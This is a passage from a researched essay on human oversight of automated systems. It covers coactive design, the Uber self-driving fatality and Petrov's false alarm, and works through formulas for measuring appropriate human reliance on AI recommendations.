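The IHMC team ran into the first gap when it tried to automate the grasping and lifting of the hose. It recorded a successful attempt as a script and had the robot replay it. The robot could not verify its own grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to do so, which led to "many frustrating failures". The team then played the script one step at a time and showed the operator each action in advance. The operator could see a mistake coming, but could only abort and write a new script. The team was satisfied only with a third version, which let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

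The story also shows a limit of the method. A table that rates the robot red for verifying its grasp gives a reason to avoid the first script, but the team seems to have learned this mainly by failing. The ratings are also a designer's judgments. The yellow cells in the dermatologist's column assume that she will make the result more reliable, but some physicians in the CORA experiment gave up a right answer when the program was wrong, so a person who is able to help evidently does not always do so.

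### The dispute over autonomy

Coactive design began partly as a criticism of how engineers thought about autonomy. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is roughly what happens when someone reviews a recommendation. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that such levels are a poor guide to design.

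One of their objections is that "autonomous" can mean either self-sufficient (the machine needs no help) or self-directed (nobody controls it). Their example is a machine at the sixth level that can do the whole task but acts only on a person's instructions. It is semi-autonomous on the scale, fully autonomous in the first sense and not autonomous in the second.

Another objection is that a machine may in effect make the decision even when it only collects options for a person, which seems less autonomous than selecting among them. This can happen if the machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn about them. For example, a physician may have the final say among three suggested diagnoses, but this is of little use if the machine left out the right one.

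The sixth level also has a gap in directability. The computer must inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the functions in the scheme, such as requesting options, approving an action and starting it, do not include stopping it.

Instead of assigning a level of autonomy, Johnson and colleagues drew up an early interdependence table in 2011. A person who approves an action depends on the machine for the proposed action, the reasoning behind it and the machine's confidence in it. The machine depends on the person for approval and for constraints on what it may do. Coactive design thus treats explanation as something an approver needs, but the table does not specify how good the reasoning must be for the person to tell a right proposal from a wrong one.

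Johnson and Bradshaw later put the criticism more sharply in a volume that Lawless co-edited, calling "autonomy" at best a "wishful mnemonic", a label that describes what designers hope for instead of what the machine does, and at worst a costly and potentially deadly misconception. They think the word encourages engineers to pursue flawless independent machines instead of machines that work well with people. The University of Colorado's summary of *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, a 2013 article by Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods, lists a related myth, that full autonomy would remove the need for human collaboration. In *No AI Is an Island* (2019), Johnson and Vera urge AI researchers to let the demands of teamwork guide which capabilities they build and how.

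Lawless is more hopeful about autonomy than Johnson and Bradshaw are. He edited a 2025 book called *Interdependent human-machine teams: The Path to Autonomy*. The disagreement is partly about words, since Lawless usually writes about autonomous teams that include people, while Johnson and Bradshaw object to the ideal of a machine that needs nobody. But their goals also differ, because Lawless treats understanding interdependence as a step towards autonomy, while Johnson and Bradshaw think a machine's independence is useful mainly for improving interdependence.

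As machines improve, some of the coactive designers' examples become weaker, but their main argument still holds. In 2014 Johnson and colleagues wrote that software for recognising the hose would never be as reliable as the operator, a rash prediction for so simple an object. They also wrote that the table must change as the design does. If a machine becomes green for a subtask, a person may still make it more reliable, but only if she catches more errors than she introduces.

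### Two senses of interdependence compared

The two accounts conflict over whether overlapping abilities help a team. Lawless holds that redundant members weaken it. Johnson and colleagues tell designers to look for overlaps, because a partner with the same ability can help when the other fails. In the hose task, both the robot and the operator could position the hand, but neither was perfectly reliable, so the team supported both methods. A person who checks a machine's recommendation overlaps with the machine in the same way. Coactive design clearly has a place for that person, but a defender of Lawless's theory would have to argue separately that the person is not redundant.

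They also disagree about how far the contributions of a team's members can be separated. An interdependence analysis assumes that a designer can list subtasks and judge what each partner contributes to them. If the members' contributions cannot be separated, as Lawless maintains, the designer could not fill in the table. Johnson and colleagues criticise older methods for doing no more than dividing up the work, but their own method still requires contributions to be at least partly separable.

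Coactive design offers clearly more practical guidance than Lawless's entropy model. A designer can complete a table in an afternoon and have a list of things to display and controls to add. The entropy model has no comparable procedure, because nobody knows how to measure its terms.

Coactive design and Lawless's account are closer on testability. Anyone can test whether an interface meets a particular requirement, for example by asking an operator to verify a grasp from the screen. Researchers can also remove one control and count the errors that get through. The general claim that teams do well with sufficient observability, predictability and directability is harder to refute. If a team fails, a defender can always say that one of the three was insufficient, much as Lawless can attribute a failure to structural entropy. Coactive designers can avoid this by writing down the requirements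 before the trial, which their method allows.

### Actual and believed dependence

An interdependence table records what the designer thinks the partners can do, which may differ from what the partners themselves believe. Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi analyse this difference in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), a theoretical article in a collection edited by Lawless, Sofge and Lofaro (2023). The article's dependence networks map who needs whom for which task.

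They say that an agent has the power to do a task if its probability of success is above some high threshold. Agent i then objectively depends on agent j for task τ when i lacks this power and j has it:

ObjDep(i, j, τ) = LoPow(i, τ) ∧ Pow(j, τ),

where LoPow stands for lack of power, ∧ means "and", and everything holds for a particular context and time. This can be true without either agent knowing it. Subjective dependence is what i believes about the matter, and it is subjective dependence that guides what i does. The belief "might be illusory and wrong". A person may rely on a partner who cannot do the task, even when she could do it herself.

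This describes some overreliance well. A physician who can diagnose a rash but believes she needs the program may defer to it on cases she would have got right. Underreliance can occur when she needs the program but does not realize it. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that agents do not really have a power unless they know they have it. By that reasoning, a button for correcting the program gives a physician no directability if she does not know the button exists.

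Accurate beliefs about dependence are still not enough for a person to check a machine's recommendation. Power requires only a high probability of success, so a program that is right nineteen times in twenty may have power, and a doctor may be correct to think she depends on it for such cases. When the program is wrong, she needs to know that this particular answer is wrong, and a dependence network doesn't contain that information.

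### Transparency in the National Academies' report

The National Academies committee approached the same problem through transparency, which it defines as how understandable and predictable a system is to the person who oversees it. This corresponds to two of the three coactive requirements, observability and predictability. The committee lists control, which would correspond to directability, separately among the things a team needs.

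The committee divides transparency into two parts. Display transparency gives a person a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Explainability provides, after the fact, the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. The committee thinks people who have to act quickly will rely mainly on the display, and explanations will mostly improve their understanding for next time. Where people have time to read and think, explanations can affect the decision itself. A radiologist with a scan and a written rationale usually has that time, if her caseload allows it.

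The report cites fairly encouraging evidence for display transparency. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people decided whether to use an intelligent agent's suggestions. Showing them the agent's reasoning raised correct use by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct use by only a further 2%, but correct rejection by a further 14%. These results come close to measuring how well people check the agent, because they count right and wrong suggestions separately. They suggest that knowing where a machine is unsure mainly helps people reject its errors. The committee also cites a review of 15 studies that supports transparency, but adds that the studies displayed very different kinds of information and that nobody yet knows which kinds matter most.

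The committee is more cautious about explanations. They tend to increase trust even when they contain no meaningful new information, and the committee warns that this can lead to over-reliance. Familiar vocabulary can be enough to make an explanation credible. The committee wants research on how to keep explanations from creating unwarranted trust, and on better ways to show when a system is near the limits of its competence, especially when the system cannot detect those limits itself. Fong's robot is a simple example of this difficulty because it asked for help only when it was uncertain.

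The report leaves open how much real-time transparency will matter. One view is that it will matter more when machines learn, because people's understanding of them will go out of date. Another is that people in combat will be too busy to evaluate a machine, so they must learn about it in training beforehand or in a review afterwards. On this second view, a person has little chance of catching a particular error in the moment, however good the display.

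### Whether the method helps people catch errors

The best evidence for coactive design comes from the robotics competition. Johnson and colleagues came first among the 26 teams that qualified, with 52 of 60 possible points to the second team's 39. They attribute their score to resilience, since their robot fell 12 times and they often had to recover from surprises. During one drive, the car left the road on a sharp turn, and the automatic method for engaging reverse failed because the jolt had moved the robot out of position. The operator could see what was wrong and engaged reverse another way.

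Over five runs of the hose task, the team used about 50 scripts, and only half of them ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused the scripts nine times per run to verify the robot's performance and made seven corrections. Eight scripts failed anyway, and the team recovered from all eight. Keeping rarely used controls also helped. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through the virtual arm and the rest joint by joint, but three of the five runs would have failed without the joint-by-joint control.

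The operator plainly caught and corrected errors, but it is much less clear that the method was responsible. The competition had no control group, and the teams differed in their engineers and their software. The second-placed robot fell 12 times, and the winners had worked hard on reliable walking, which may explain part of their lead. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without coactive design. The three versions of the script are a better comparison, since the same team built them for the same task, but the article gives no failure rates for the first two. It also doesn't give the number of unnecessary corrections, which would correspond to underreliance.

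Mistakes are also easier to notice in physical tasks. An operator who fails to notice the machine's bad grasp on a hose will soon see the hose on the floor, while a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may learn of it months later, if at all.

Later work has extended the table more than it has tested it. In *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) consider not only whether a partner is able to play a role, but also whether the partner is willing and whether outside factors, such as workload or permission, allow it. These additions are useful for checking, because a radiologist may be able to find an error but have no time to look for one. They evaluated the framework with two interviews of two people each and a focus group of five experts, who discussed a search-and-rescue scenario. The participants could judge whether the table was useful for planning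 a team, but they did not have to catch a machine's mistake.

A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same mix of right and wrong recommendations, with the same explanations. One group would use an ordinary screen with buttons to accept or reject each recommendation. The other would use an interface built from an interdependence table, where they could also correct the program's inputs and rerun it. The researchers would then count the wrong recommendations each group caught and the right ones it rejected.

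## Shared context: what each partner knows about the situation

Coactive design helps designers decide what each partner should be able to see. It helps less when one partner's information about the situation is wrong, or when a person is unaware of the situation because she is looking at her phone, both of which happened in the same car in 2018.

### Context, situation awareness and explanation

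In their 2019 editorial, Lawless and colleagues collect several meanings of "context" without settling on one. They start with dictionary definitions, such as the "interrelated conditions in which something exists or occurs". They add that authors in *AI Magazine* often treat context as situational awareness, and they like this usage because someone can be aware of a situation without putting it into words. A context may be clear (a letter from the tax office demanding back taxes), uncertain (the fog of war) or an illusion.

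Lawless and colleagues describe shared context as an awareness that people and machines would build together, share and trust, and they present it as a goal for research. The term is easier to apply if it is defined as knowledge of the situation that both partners have and can act on. By this definition, an object recorded in a car's data log is not shared context if the operator never learns of it, and neither is a warning that arrives too late for her to brake.

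Situation awareness belongs to one person or one machine. Human-factors researchers usually divide it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Two partners can each be well aware of different parts of a situation and still have very little knowledge in common. An explanation of a single output covers only why the machine gave that answer. Feature scores can show why a program rated a patient's risk as high, but they will not show that she started a new drug yesterday if nobody entered it.

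### The Uber crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the Volvo with its own driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, about 350 feet ahead.

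| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her; classified as "other", stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
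| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
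| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | Disengaged | Brakes |

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

The constant reclassification mattered because of how the system predicted movement. It used the typical goal of each class of object, together with the object's earlier positions. But whenever the class changed, the system discarded those positions, and it takes at least two positions to work out a speed:

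speed towards the lane = change in distance ÷ time between readings.

Suppose a walker is 6 metres from the car's lane at one reading and 4.5 metres from it a second later. She is approaching at 1.5 metres per second and will reach the lane in three seconds. Without the first reading, the system would have only her distance and could not calculate her speed. The system treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes. Under both assumptions, it did not place the woman in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

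The software also did not account for pedestrians who intend to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training prepared them for it. So the company had this context but had not built it into the car.

When the system recognised the emergency, it would have had to brake harder than the 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) that Uber allowed to avoid a collision. Uber had also programmed the one-second pause, because it feared that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. The operator got no alert when the pause began. By the time the pause ended, the permitted braking could not prevent the crash, and the system was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

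### Did the car perform appropriately?

Lawless and colleagues wrote that the car "performed appropriately", and faster than its operator, but "was not programmed to share what it knew". They relied on the NTSB's preliminary findings, according to which the car first detected the woman 6 seconds before impact and selected emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact. The NTSB's final report, adopted only in November 2019, largely contradicts the claim that the car performed appropriately. The car detected the woman early, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and predicted her path wrongly until it was too late. In terms of situation awareness, it perceived her without understanding what she was or correctly anticipating where she would go.

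The second claim is partly right, since the system could have alerted the operator a second earlier than it did. But an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably still have been too late, because the NTSB's estimates imply that she had to start braking hard about two seconds before impact to stop in time. At 5.6 seconds, when she still had plenty of time, the system had only a mistaken classification, and a screen displaying "vehicle, not in our path" would have reassured her.

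The most useful information the car could have given the operator was that its classification of the object kept changing. A tone for "unidentified object ahead" at 3.8 seconds would have left her a little under two seconds to look up and brake. Whether the tone would work depends on how often the system also reclassified harmless objects, because operators learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

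The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also found that Uber had removed two other safeguards. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked ideally. Volvo's standard system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking alone would have avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations.

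By 2022, Lawless had the final report and had changed his diagnosis. *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* lists the software's flaws and blames the crash on a lack of interdependence, saying that the car and its operator "never became a team". In the coactive designers' sense, though, the two were highly interdependent. The car depended on the operator in every emergency that its own brakes could not handle, and she depended on the car to alert her to an emergency if she was not watching. Uber's design created these dependencies without supporting them. Lawless also repeats the NTSB's point that Uber increased the risk by removing redundant safety systems, which is hard to reconcile with his theory that redundant members weaken a team.

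### What Stanislav Petrov knew

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow whose staff had to check missile warnings from Soviet satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It rated the reliability of the alert as "highest" but gave no reasons. Petrov phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

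He was right. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) argue in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite probably detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The sun, the base and the satellite were in line at that moment, so the reflection could have looked like the glare of rocket exhaust.

Petrov knew nothing about the clouds. According to Forden and colleagues, he expected any American attack to be massive, and he decided nobody starts a war with just five missiles. The satellites had become part of the warning system only that year, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that he doubted the technology. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said the alert was suspiciously strong. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure this was possible under the circumstances.

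Radar operators, his second source, told him that they had registered no missiles. This was weaker evidence than it seems, because the radars would also have shown nothing during the first part of a real attack. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they had risen above the horizon, which gave perhaps 15 minutes' warning, compared with 30 from the satellites.

Bayes' rule shows how these pieces of knowledge fit together:

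odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before it × P(this alarm if there is an attack) ÷ P(this alarm if there is a fault),

where P is a probability. Petrov's view of American strategy made the first probability small, because a real attack should have produced far more than five launches. His doubts about a new system made the second one larger. The repeated alarms added less than five separate warnings would have, because they all came from one satellite looking at the same reflected light.

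Even so, Petrov told the BBC thirty years later that he had thought the odds were 50-50 and was never absolutely sure, so he overrode the warning without knowing it was false. His case is famous because he turned out to be right, so it cannot show how often officers with similar hunches would be wrong. Any decision to launch lay several levels of command above him, so he did not prevent a war single-handedly, though some accounts suggest he did.

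An explanation might not have helped Petrov. A modern system could have displayed "infrared signal consistent with five missile plumes, all checks passed", which would have described its processing accurately but strongly supported the wrong conclusion. Petrov's advantage was that he had knowledge the machine lacked, which researchers call private information when they study it in experiments. Forden and colleagues report that the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite the following year to view the same place from a different orbit, so that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

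### Machines that check people

Lawless wants context to pass in both directions. A machine should tell its human partners whenever it detects a change that affects the team. It should also detect when one of them is complacent or malicious, and then object or act. By this standard, the Uber car should have detected that its operator was not watching and stopped safely.

Uber introduced part of this after the crash. A new camera system detects when the operator has looked away from the road for several seconds, alerts her and sends a report to a supervisor. Uber also put a second person back in the car.

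In fighter aircraft, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness from gravitational forces in an F-16 and survived because the system activated. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, in an undated count, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, a type of accident that accounts for three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

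Auto GCAS faces the same problem of false alarms as Uber's braking system, because a needless pull-up in combat could be dangerous. The U.S. Air Force requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. This task is fairly narrow. The system needs data on the terrain and the aircraft's flight path, but it does not have to evaluate the pilot's tactics, and hardly any pilot intends to hit the ground.

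One objection to Lawless's demand is that it has the machine judge when people have failed, although people were supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. If the machine's assessment of the situation is wrong, it may treat a correct override as a human error. Petrov is the clearest example. The protocol required him to rely on the computer readouts, but he froze for several seconds and then rejected them. A machine designed to detect complacent or malicious officers could easily have classed him as one and passed on the warning without him.

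The objection is much weaker when a machine only checks whether a person is able to do her job. A camera can detect that an operator is not looking at the road even if the driving system has mistaken a pedestrian for a bicycle. But a machine that overrules a person's judgment about the task must be right about the task, and the person was there to check whether it was.

### Responsibility and the right to act

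One way to limit this danger is to decide in advance what a machine may do on its own. Gillespie, in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022), starts from the legal requirement that an inquiry must be able to trace every decision and action of the team to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. A human leads the team, and the machine's parts form a hierarchy below the leader. Each part has an "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without referring to the part above it.

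Before acting, each part predicts the consequences of its options, ranks them and checks whether it is authorised to take the highest-ranked one. If not, it checks another. If it isn't authorised to take any of them, it switches to a fail-safe plan and informs its superior. Learning software can propose options but cannot widen its own authority. A designer could then authorise an aircraft to pull up to avoid a crash without authorising it to choose a target.

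Gillespie accepts that the team leader cannot question every decision before the machine acts. He therefore proposes triggers that refer certain critical types of action to the leader first, and he insists that people need enough time and information to decide carefully. These triggers depend on the machine recognising that an action is critical. The Uber system did so 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a referral to help.

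He also suggests that a person who cannot easily follow a learning algorithm's reasons can still accept its decision if it seems sensible and fits her own understanding of the problem. This is a low standard for a check, because wrong decisions can also seem sensible. It would make the leader answerable for a mistake she had no real way to detect.

### When there is no time to read

A person can check a recommendation before it takes effect only if

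time to notice + time to read + time to judge + time to act ≤ time available.

In the Uber crash, the operator had about 3.5 seconds from the first detection. People read roughly four words a second, so she could have read about 14 words, with no time left to think or brake. A loud tone could have made her look up, but she would then have had to check the road herself. Petrov had minutes, long enough to hear from colleagues and probably to read a short rationale.

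If there is too little time to check during the event, people have to check before or after it. Beforehand, they can test the system, restrict where it operates and decide what it is authorised to do. For example, Uber could have tested its software with simulated jaywalkers, much as it trained its operators to watch for them.

Afterwards, they can learn from the records, but only if somebody reviews them. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. In the eleven months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phones, but the NTSB found no evidence that, before the crash, anyone had reviewed footage of the operator involved. As Lawless points out, the NTSB took more than a year to explain the crash fully. That was too late for the woman who died, but such an investigation can prevent later accidents. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a revised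 version of the software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### Doubts about explainable AI in military use

Lawless and colleagues give the speed of modern combat as a reason for machines to compute context. They note that hypersonic missiles and swarms of drones are shortening decision times, and ask what happens if AI systems alone must determine the context because people are too slow. The same speed is a reason to doubt that explanations will help in combat, since people who are too slow to follow the situation are also too slow to read an explanation of it.

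In 2022 Lawless wrote that machines could not yet explain themselves in real time. Language models can now produce a written rationale within seconds, but soldiers still need time to read it. The rationale may also be wrong and still create the unwarranted trust that the National Academies committee warned about. Gillespie discusses a pilot who is about to release a weapon at a target that a machine has identified. His main concerns are an unbroken link to the weapon and reliable identification of targets and civilians, and an explanation would not provide either.

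This argument is strongest for missile defence and close combat. It is weaker for decisions that take hours, such as choosing the next day's targets, because an analyst has time to compare the machine's reasons with images and reports from other sources.

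## How to tell whether a person is checking

An analyst who has hours to compare a machine's reasons with other reports may still approve its recommendation without opening any of those reports. Her employer sees only the approval and can't tell whether she checked. Researchers have the same difficulty, because checking happens mostly in a person's head. They measure other things instead, and several of these sound alike even though one can rise while another falls.

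### Trust, agreement and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so it can differ from what a person does. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust her bank adviser but follows the advice because it still seems her best option. Answers to questionnaires about trust are still somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on a system more also agreed with its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement.

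Agreement, the share of final answers that match the machine's, can rise while reliance falls. For example, a trainee might copy a program's answer in 80% of cases, then learn the subject and match the program in 90% of cases while ignoring it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore holds that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matched the advice.

Reliance can also rise while appropriate reliance falls, as when someone who used to reject four in ten wrong recommendations starts accepting every recommendation. Complementary performance, by contrast, is a property of the team, so it can disappear without any change in the person's behaviour if her employer replaces the machine with a better one.

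### Higher accuracy with fewer errors caught

In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so the team's accuracy depends on just three numbers:

team accuracy = p·f + (1 − p)·o.

Here p is the machine's accuracy, f is the share of its right recommendations that the person follows, and o is the share of its wrong ones that she overrides. Suppose the machine is right 80% of the time and makes 1,000 recommendations, and then someone changes the screen, perhaps by adding explanations:

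| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 800 | 720 (f = 0.90) | 768 (f = 0.96) |
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 200 | 80 (o = 0.40) | 50 (o = 0.25) |
| Team accuracy | 80.0% | 81.8% |

The new screen makes the team more accurate because the person accepts 48 more right recommendations, though they also accept 30 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (48 ÷ 30), the old screen was better.

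She has mainly become more willing to accept the machine's recommendations, and is probably no worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way of separating a person's ability from her willingness to say yes, measures the ability as z(f) + z(o), where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Her score barely changed, from 1.03 with the old screen to 1.08 with the new one.

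A person who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones can improve in the same way. If she follows 70% of recommendations at random, the team scores 62%, and if she follows 90% at random, it scores 74%. Anything that makes people follow the machine more often will look helpful if the machine is usually right and the researcher reports only accuracy. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) makes this point and shows that counting how often people follow the machine is no better a measure. If seven of ten recommendations are right and a person follows seven, she may end up with ten, eight, six or four right answers, depending on which seven she follows.

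In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as a sign that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong.

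### What changes as machines improve

The team beats the machine alone when p·f + (1 − p)·o is greater than p, which simplifies to

(1 − p)·o > p·(1 − f).

For the team to do better than the machine alone, the person must reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. This becomes harder as the machine improves, because it makes fewer errors for her to catch and she has more chances to reject a right recommendation. The table gives the largest share of right recommendations she can reject before the team does worse than the machine.

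| Machine's accuracy | If she catches every error | If she catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10 |
| 95% | 1 in 19 | about 1 in 48 |
| 99% | 1 in 99 | about 1 in 248 |

When a machine is right 95% of the time, a person who catches every error still makes the team less accurate than the machine alone if she rejects more than one in 19 of its correct recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues derive a related limit for a machine that is right a fraction p of the time. If a person follows less than 2p − 1 of all its recommendations (90% when p is 95%), the team cannot match the machine's accuracy, however well she chooses which ones to reject.

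A reviewer might follow 95% of a machine's correct recommendations and override half of its wrong ones. With a machine that is right 80% of the time, the team scores 86%. With one that is right 95% of the time, the team scores just under 93%. She handles more recommendations appropriately with the second machine, but that machine would score higher without her.

This is a serious argument against having people review everything a very accurate machine produces, but it assumes all mistakes are equally bad. Over 10,000 cases with a machine that is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and rejects 5% of right answers stops 200 mistakes and introduces 475. Her review still reduces total harm if each mistake she stops would have done more than about 2.4 times the harm of each one she introduces. That could well be true if the machine's mistakes are missed cancers and hers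 are needless second scans.

The table also holds the person's behaviour fixed, which is unrealistic. A better machine's errors may be harder to spot, and people may check it less carefully. One alternative is to give people only some of the cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested policies for an online fact-checking task and favour automating the cases where the machine is confident and sending the uncertain ones to people. The person then works where p is lower, so she has more errors to find and fewer right answers to change by mistake, but she never sees the machine's confident mistakes.

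### Asking for an answer before the advice

Even f and o can make a person seem good at catching the machine's errors when she hasn't checked its recommendations at all. Someone who ignores the machine and is right 70% of the time on her own will "follow" 70% of its right recommendations and "override" 70% of its wrong ones.

Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by recording an answer before the person sees the advice. They then count only the cases in which the advice could have changed a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse:

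- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where she began wrong and the machine was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps the right answer, out of those where she began right and the machine was wrong.

A person who ignores the machine scores 0% on relative AI reliance and 100% on relative self-reliance. The physicians in the CORA study scored about 64% and 65%, respectively. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance and trust hardly changed.

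These measures exclude every case in which the person and the machine start with the same answer, because reliance cannot be detected there. The excluded cases include those in which the machine confirms a person's mistake, which may be the hardest errors to catch. Asking people for a first answer also changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions do not include this step, and that people may cling to their first answer.

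The review by Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have not settled on one approach. Of its 22 studies, ten assess only the final decision against the advice, ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two use a "dominance" view, which classifies the machine's influence as beneficial or harmful for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer. Thirteen studies report overreliance, but only eight report underreliance. Eight report how often people's answers agree with the machine's, which does not show whether people were right to agree.

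The term "overreliance" can refer to different calculations. The review's formula divides the number of right answers people gave up by the number of cases in which they first disagreed with the machine. In the CORA study, physicians gave up 17 right answers and there were at least 219 disagreements, so the formula gives at most 8%. Dividing instead by the 48 cases in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong gives 35%. The second figure is much more informative about checking, because the first falls whenever the machine corrects more people.

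Raees and Papangelis add that nearly all of these measures assume a fixed right answer, but a language model's output can be partly right. If a reviewer corrects one false sentence in a summary and misses another, it is unclear whether she followed the recommendation or overrode it.

### Grading by outcome and by strategy

All of these measures depend on whether the recommendation turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues that it can be unfair. For example, a machine might recommend approving two identical loan applications. The loan officer agrees both times, and one borrower later defaults. An outcome-graded measure would count her as relying appropriately on the recommendation for the repaid loan and over-relying on the other, although nothing she could have known distinguished them.

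They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which treats a person's reliance as appropriate if she accepts advice when she can expect the machine to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. For example, if people are right 60% of the time and a machine is right 99.999% of the time, an uncertain person should accept the machine's answer. Accepting it was still appropriate even if the answer later proves to be one of the machine's rare mistakes.

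A person who knows only her own and the machine's past success rates will always rely on whichever is better, so the team can never beat both. She can do better if she knows when the machine fails. For example, an experienced photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow, and a doctor who knows that a test almost never gives false positives can accept its positive results and look closely at the negative ones. Fok and Weld think an explanation rarely helps her further unless it lets her verify the answer.

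Strategy grading is fairer to an individual, but it is a poor test of checking, because someone who approves everything from the 99.999% machine without looking gets a perfect grade. Outcome grading is less unfair in an experiment, where luck tends to even out over many cases and both groups can see the same cases.

Fok and Weld also point out that good reliance does not guarantee good decisions. In their example, a machine sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let Avery and Blake recognise every right answer. Both accept the right answers and replace the wrong ones with their own, which are right 80% of the time for Avery and 50% for Blake. With so many possible answers, the formula needs another term, c, for the share of overrides that end in the right answer:

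team accuracy = p·f + (1 − p)·o·c.

Avery scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, although both have perfect outcome-graded reliance. They are equally good at overriding, but Avery is better at correcting. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should judge a team mainly by its overall performance. That is reasonable for choosing between systems, but overall performance can improve while people catch fewer errors, as happened with the two screens.

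### The price of vigilance

A person who can catch a machine's errors may still decide that looking for them isn't worth the effort. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human–AI contracting paradox. As a machine's errors become rarer, an employer has to pay more to keep people looking for them. The employer may then sensibly delay adopting the machine, let it work alone and accept some failures, or buy a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

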